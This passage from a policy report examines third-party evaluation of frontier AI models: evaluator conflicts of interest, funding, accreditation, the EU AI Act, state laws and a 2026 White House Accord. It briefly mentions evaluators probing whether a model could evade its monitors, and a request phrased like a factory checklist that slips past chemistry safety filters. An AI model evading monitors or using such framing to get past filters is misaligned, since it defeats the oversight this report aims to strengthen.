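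Factories in Gujarat also had a legal duty to let auditors in, whereas most outside evaluations of AI still depend on the developer's invitation. AI has few interchangeable evaluators, unlike Gujarat with its many auditors. Finally, METR receives no fee that a central pool could replace. The experiment is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay a commercial evaluator, but much weaker evidence about whether friendship, ideology or the wish to keep access biases evaluators.

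A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favorable results about 27% more often than other studies. Companies may sponsor studies of more promising products, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

### What could reduce the bias

The developers' voluntary accord with the Trump administration does not define who counts as independent, so evaluators and their clients mostly make their own rules. Disclosure is the easiest rule to add, and it is useful because critics would not have known about the job talks if METR had not disclosed them. But a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic cannot tell how far to adjust the evaluator's estimate. Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that people do not have to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgment. This protects against bias better than disclosing friendships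 does, but it fails when the developer redacts the most important evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment of the company's speedup.

A cooling-off period temporarily bars people from moving between evaluators and developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions such periods as a way to protect a developer's secrets, presumably by stopping an evaluator from taking them straight to a competitor. To protect independence, the rule would also have to stop evaluators from joining the company they had just assessed, and former employees from assessing their old employer. Sarbanes-Oxley sets a one-year period when a member of the audit team becomes a top financial officer of the client. Even a year might put off talented researchers, who can earn far more at a developer than at a nonprofit, but a ban on job talks during an assessment would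 be only a small burden on them.

Pooled funding would keep an evaluator's report from depending on one company's money. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund to which frontier developers would contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would convene its founding members to provide the first money. Philanthropy has made up the shortfall so far, but it is unpredictable and too small. A pool would make an evaluator less dependent on OpenAI or Google alone but still dependent on the industry, and companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results.

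Other industries have separated payment from control to different degrees, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes.

| Body | Who pays | Who controls the work |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees | The board, under the US financial markets regulator |
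| Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, when it orders an expert review of a firm | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years | Trustees must agree before a member loses a contract |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Committees independent of the sponsors |

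Meta's Oversight Board depends on the company to add money to the trust that funds it. The PCAOB has a more secure income because its fees are compulsory, but American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for supervising evaluators, but only a partial one for assigning them.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a law requiring developers to pay into a fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Paying no bonus for failures would remove the incentive that a prize competition creates to find more of them. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could block the repeat tests. This reserve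 is the nearest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it may matter more than how evaluators are assigned.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would combine several of these remedies. The clearinghouse would accredit evaluators against minimum standards, oversee their work, and collect fees from developers. It would also assign an evaluator to each audit, so developers could no longer shop around for a lenient one.

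However, developers would choose whether to join the fee scheme, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out unless customers, insurers or a law gave it a reason to join. Compulsory fees would solve this but would require an act of Congress.

Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They conclude that private evaluators should do the testing under an agency's oversight. But a president could also pressure the agency that picks the evaluators. A clearinghouse could reduce this risk by choosing qualified evaluators at random and publishing the result of each draw. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests that a nongovernmental body might be less exposed to political changes and government salary limits.

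Accreditation would let officials check an evaluator's competence and conflicts of interest before they needed its work. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes that a body independent of industry approve evaluators in the EU and review them periodically. The body would also audit the EU AI Office's own evaluations, which is one of the few available remedies for a government's own bias. Accreditors could also hide test cases with known problems in an evaluator's ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do, to see whether the evaluator finds them.

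There is no agreement yet on what an AI evaluator must know, and no institutions exist to certify evaluators. Strict rules could favor existing organizations, whose methods would become the standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have covered too little to change employers' behavior much.

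### Are there enough independent experts?

AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. Someone who has trained a large model knows which internal records to ask for and can recognize an evasive answer. If a government excluded everyone who had recently worked for a developer, lived with one of its employees or taken money from its investors, it might lose many of the people who can check a claim about deceptive models.

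Neutral assignment also achieves little in a small field. If only three organizations can assess a risk and one has a conflict, the assignment must go to one of the other two, and both may want future access to the same developer. According to Gyges, METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic alone employs thousands.

But a shortage of experts justifies fewer exceptions to conflict-of-interest rules than the industry might like, because the rules can apply to particular people and companies. A former OpenAI researcher could still assess Google, for example. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with relevant business ties discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations their ties affect. Similarly, a former Anthropic employee could explain how Anthropic's monitoring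 works while someone without ties to the company wrote the conclusion.

Much of the evaluation work doesn't require deep knowledge of model training. A bank examiner could check whether anyone at a company responded to its monitoring alarms, and a university chemist could judge whether a model's advice about a toxic compound was correct. Governments could reserve the few experts in model training for questions that only they can answer, and use part of a pooled fund to train more of them.

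## Which laws and pledges require outside evaluation?

In early December 2026, no law in force in the EU or the United States required an outsider to evaluate every new frontier model before its release. The closest things to such a requirement were a European code that developers can choose to sign and an American accord with no legal force.

| Instrument | Must an outsider evaluate the model? | Who picks the outsider? | What counts as independent? | Who receives the results? | What if the developer does nothing? |
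|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission decides to use one | The Commission | No ties to any AI provider | The Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | Listed qualifications cover expertise, security and confidentiality | The EU AI Office | It must justify the omission to the AI Office |
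| California's SB 53 | No, but the developer must disclose any outsider's role | The developer | No definition | The public, in summary | No penalty, if it discloses this and has not promised otherwise |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, as in California | The developer | No definition | The public, in summary | As in California |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | An outsider must check the safety controls, but not necessarily test the model | The developer | No definition | A committee of the developer's board | No legal penalty |

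### The EU's act and its code

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models and attack them in search of weaknesses, but they can use their own staff for all of it. The requirement to use outsiders comes from the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the code of practice, which gives developers one way to show that they comply with the act. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

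Signing the code is voluntary. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and prove its compliance another way.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer may skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparable in safety to another model, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

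The first exception depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This exception saves scarce evaluators from retesting every minor update. But an update could leave a model's chemistry scores unchanged while making it more willing to answer requests written like factory checklists. The developer could then conclude in good faith that the new model was as safe as the old one, and no outsider would test it with such requests before release.

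A developer that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organizations can test for loss of control, so this exception could apply often. A developer could also cause its own shortage of evaluators by offering so little time or money that no good evaluator accepts.

The developer chooses its evaluators, and the code's qualifications for evaluators would not by themselves exclude a firm that also sells the developer consulting services. The code is stronger on reporting, because a signatory's safety report to the AI Office must include any available reports from its outside evaluators or explain why there were none. Officials can therefore read the chemist's own account of the checklist trick, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, instead of one line in the developer's summary. Regulators don't routinely receive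 outsiders' reports under any other instrument in the table.

Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules on testing and disclosure. These promises overlap with the safe harbor that researchers proposed in 2024.

### When the Commission appoints the experts

Article 92 of the act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. It can do so if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint experts to do the work, but they must be independent of all AI providers. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

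This is the arrangement now in force that most resembles the reformed system in Gujarat, where factories did not choose their own auditors. But it is an investigative power rather than a routine check, so many models may never be evaluated this way.

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties did (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

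The AI Office began by sending letters requesting information in August, and on September 1 the Commission confirmed that they had gone to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some letters concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies when she spoke to Euractiv, so the public can't tell whether the office asked any particular developer about its outside evaluators.

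On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. A recall would still take much more than a letter. The Commission can make a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concerns, and outside experts could matter most in that evaluation.

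Such an investigation could take years. In October the Commission circulated draft rules on the time limit for imposing a fine. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the limit would be five years, that any of six investigative steps would restart it, and that the total could not exceed ten years. These rules would stop a developer from escaping a fine by prolonging a dispute over access. But a fine imposed eight years later would not stop criminals from using the model in the meantime.

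Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing those risks.

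The disclosure has some legal force because a developer must follow its own framework. If it promises to have outsiders test whether each model can help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This makes existing promises more reliable. But a developer that made no such promise would face no penalty for skipping the test, so the law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

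SB 1047, a California bill that preceded SB 53, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not require outside evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, which also relies on published frameworks and has no such requirement. Developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports, and it could make use of findings from outside evaluators.

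These disclosures can still help officials decide which developers to question. If one developer reports a month of outside testing for biological risks and a competitor with a similar model reports none, officials know to question the competitor, although the disclosures don't show them what its model can do.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The accord is fewer than 400 words long.

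*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a developer should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should check it too. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

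The outsider's job is therefore to judge whether the controls work, which may or may not involve testing the model. METR might look for ways a model could evade its monitors, while an accounting firm might check whether staff followed up each alarm. Either would satisfy the Accord. An auditor who examined only procedures could give a good report to a company whose filters would all miss the chemist's checklist trick.

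The reports go to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers sends them to the government. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise. He called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into "laws or regulations".

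The Accord also had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. The White House published the deadlines on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee.

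The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company can meet its first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has standards to audit against, although an auditor who started early could point out weaknesses in the draft standards.

Avani Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped design. Without these definitions, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits of this kind and would benefit if the companies adopted the standards she recommends. But her description of the gap is accurate, and people who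 don't sell audits have made similar complaints. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Tom Wheeler argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

### Proposals for binding rules

Members of Congress have proposed several stronger bills, none of which has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main ones, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

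The proposals differ in how involved the government would be. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put the government's own evaluators inside AI companies. Officials would learn about problems directly, but the government would have to recruit people it has struggled to hire. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

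A bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, takes a lighter approach. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part to make the wording more precise.

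A license, like accreditation, would let officials reject an unsuitable evaluator in advance. Without one, the government has to discover from the evaluator's report that the evaluator is unsuitable. This is a more serious problem in Anthropic's draft than it would be elsewhere, because the government would need evidence strong enough to persuade a court, and a developer's lawyers would probably attack any weakness in the evaluation.

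Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill on September 24. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A year-long violation could cost about $91 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

More than 20 governments, including Germany and Canada, declared on September 21 that developers of the most powerful models should have to test them and submit to outside review, according to AFP. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign. Britain instead wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, the Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30.

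### Compulsion or consent

The main argument for a legal duty is that companies can opt out of voluntary commitments. Meta stayed out of the EU's code, Microsoft stayed out of the Accord, and Anthropic kept one of its strongest models from UK AISI. Hatheway argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives and public safety diverge, and that testing should not rely on companies' assurances alone. A developer that expects an embarrassing result has the most reason to decline an evaluation, and its model may be the one officials most need to know about.

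Drug approval is the usual precedent for mandatory evaluation. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". The comparison has limits, because AI has no settled equivalent of the clinical trial. An article in Just Security, an online journal, argues that Executive Order 14409 created much of what a mandatory system would need, including a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity, but did not make evaluation mandatory.

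This is also one of the better arguments for voluntary arrangements. A law that names particular tests could oblige companies to keep running them after models have learned to pass. If every developer suddenly needed an evaluator, the few good evaluators could not serve them all, and less competent firms would take the remaining work. Some in the Trump administration worried instead that an earlier draft of the order could slow American companies competing with China, and Trump pulled it over those concerns in May, hours before he was due to sign it.

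Developers have also voluntarily given outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. Anthropic, for example, let six METR employees inside the company, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required. A company that invites evaluators because it wants their advice may answer questions that a company forced to admit them would send to its lawyers. But such deep access lasts only as long as the company is willing to give it, so a government cannot rely on it.

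Voluntary promises can have legal consequences too. In 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that both outsiders and their own staff would test the security of their models. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer* argues that such promises strengthen the position of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a signatory of the Accord advertised an independent audit that never took place, the commission might have a case. Its case would be much weaker if the audit took place but the auditor was lenient, because the Accord does not define "independent".

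A law could require developers to have an outsider test each major model, set rules on conflicts of interest, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that officials update as the science improves. The EU's code already works somewhat like this for the companies that signed it. The law would differ mainly in making the duty binding and giving the regulator a say in who evaluates the models.

Such a duty would be of little use without enough officials to read the results. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by people who drafted the EU's code supports expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The government is not on the Accord's list of audit recipients. The six companies could correct that before their auditors start by requiring in each contract that CAISI receive the full report at the same time as the board.
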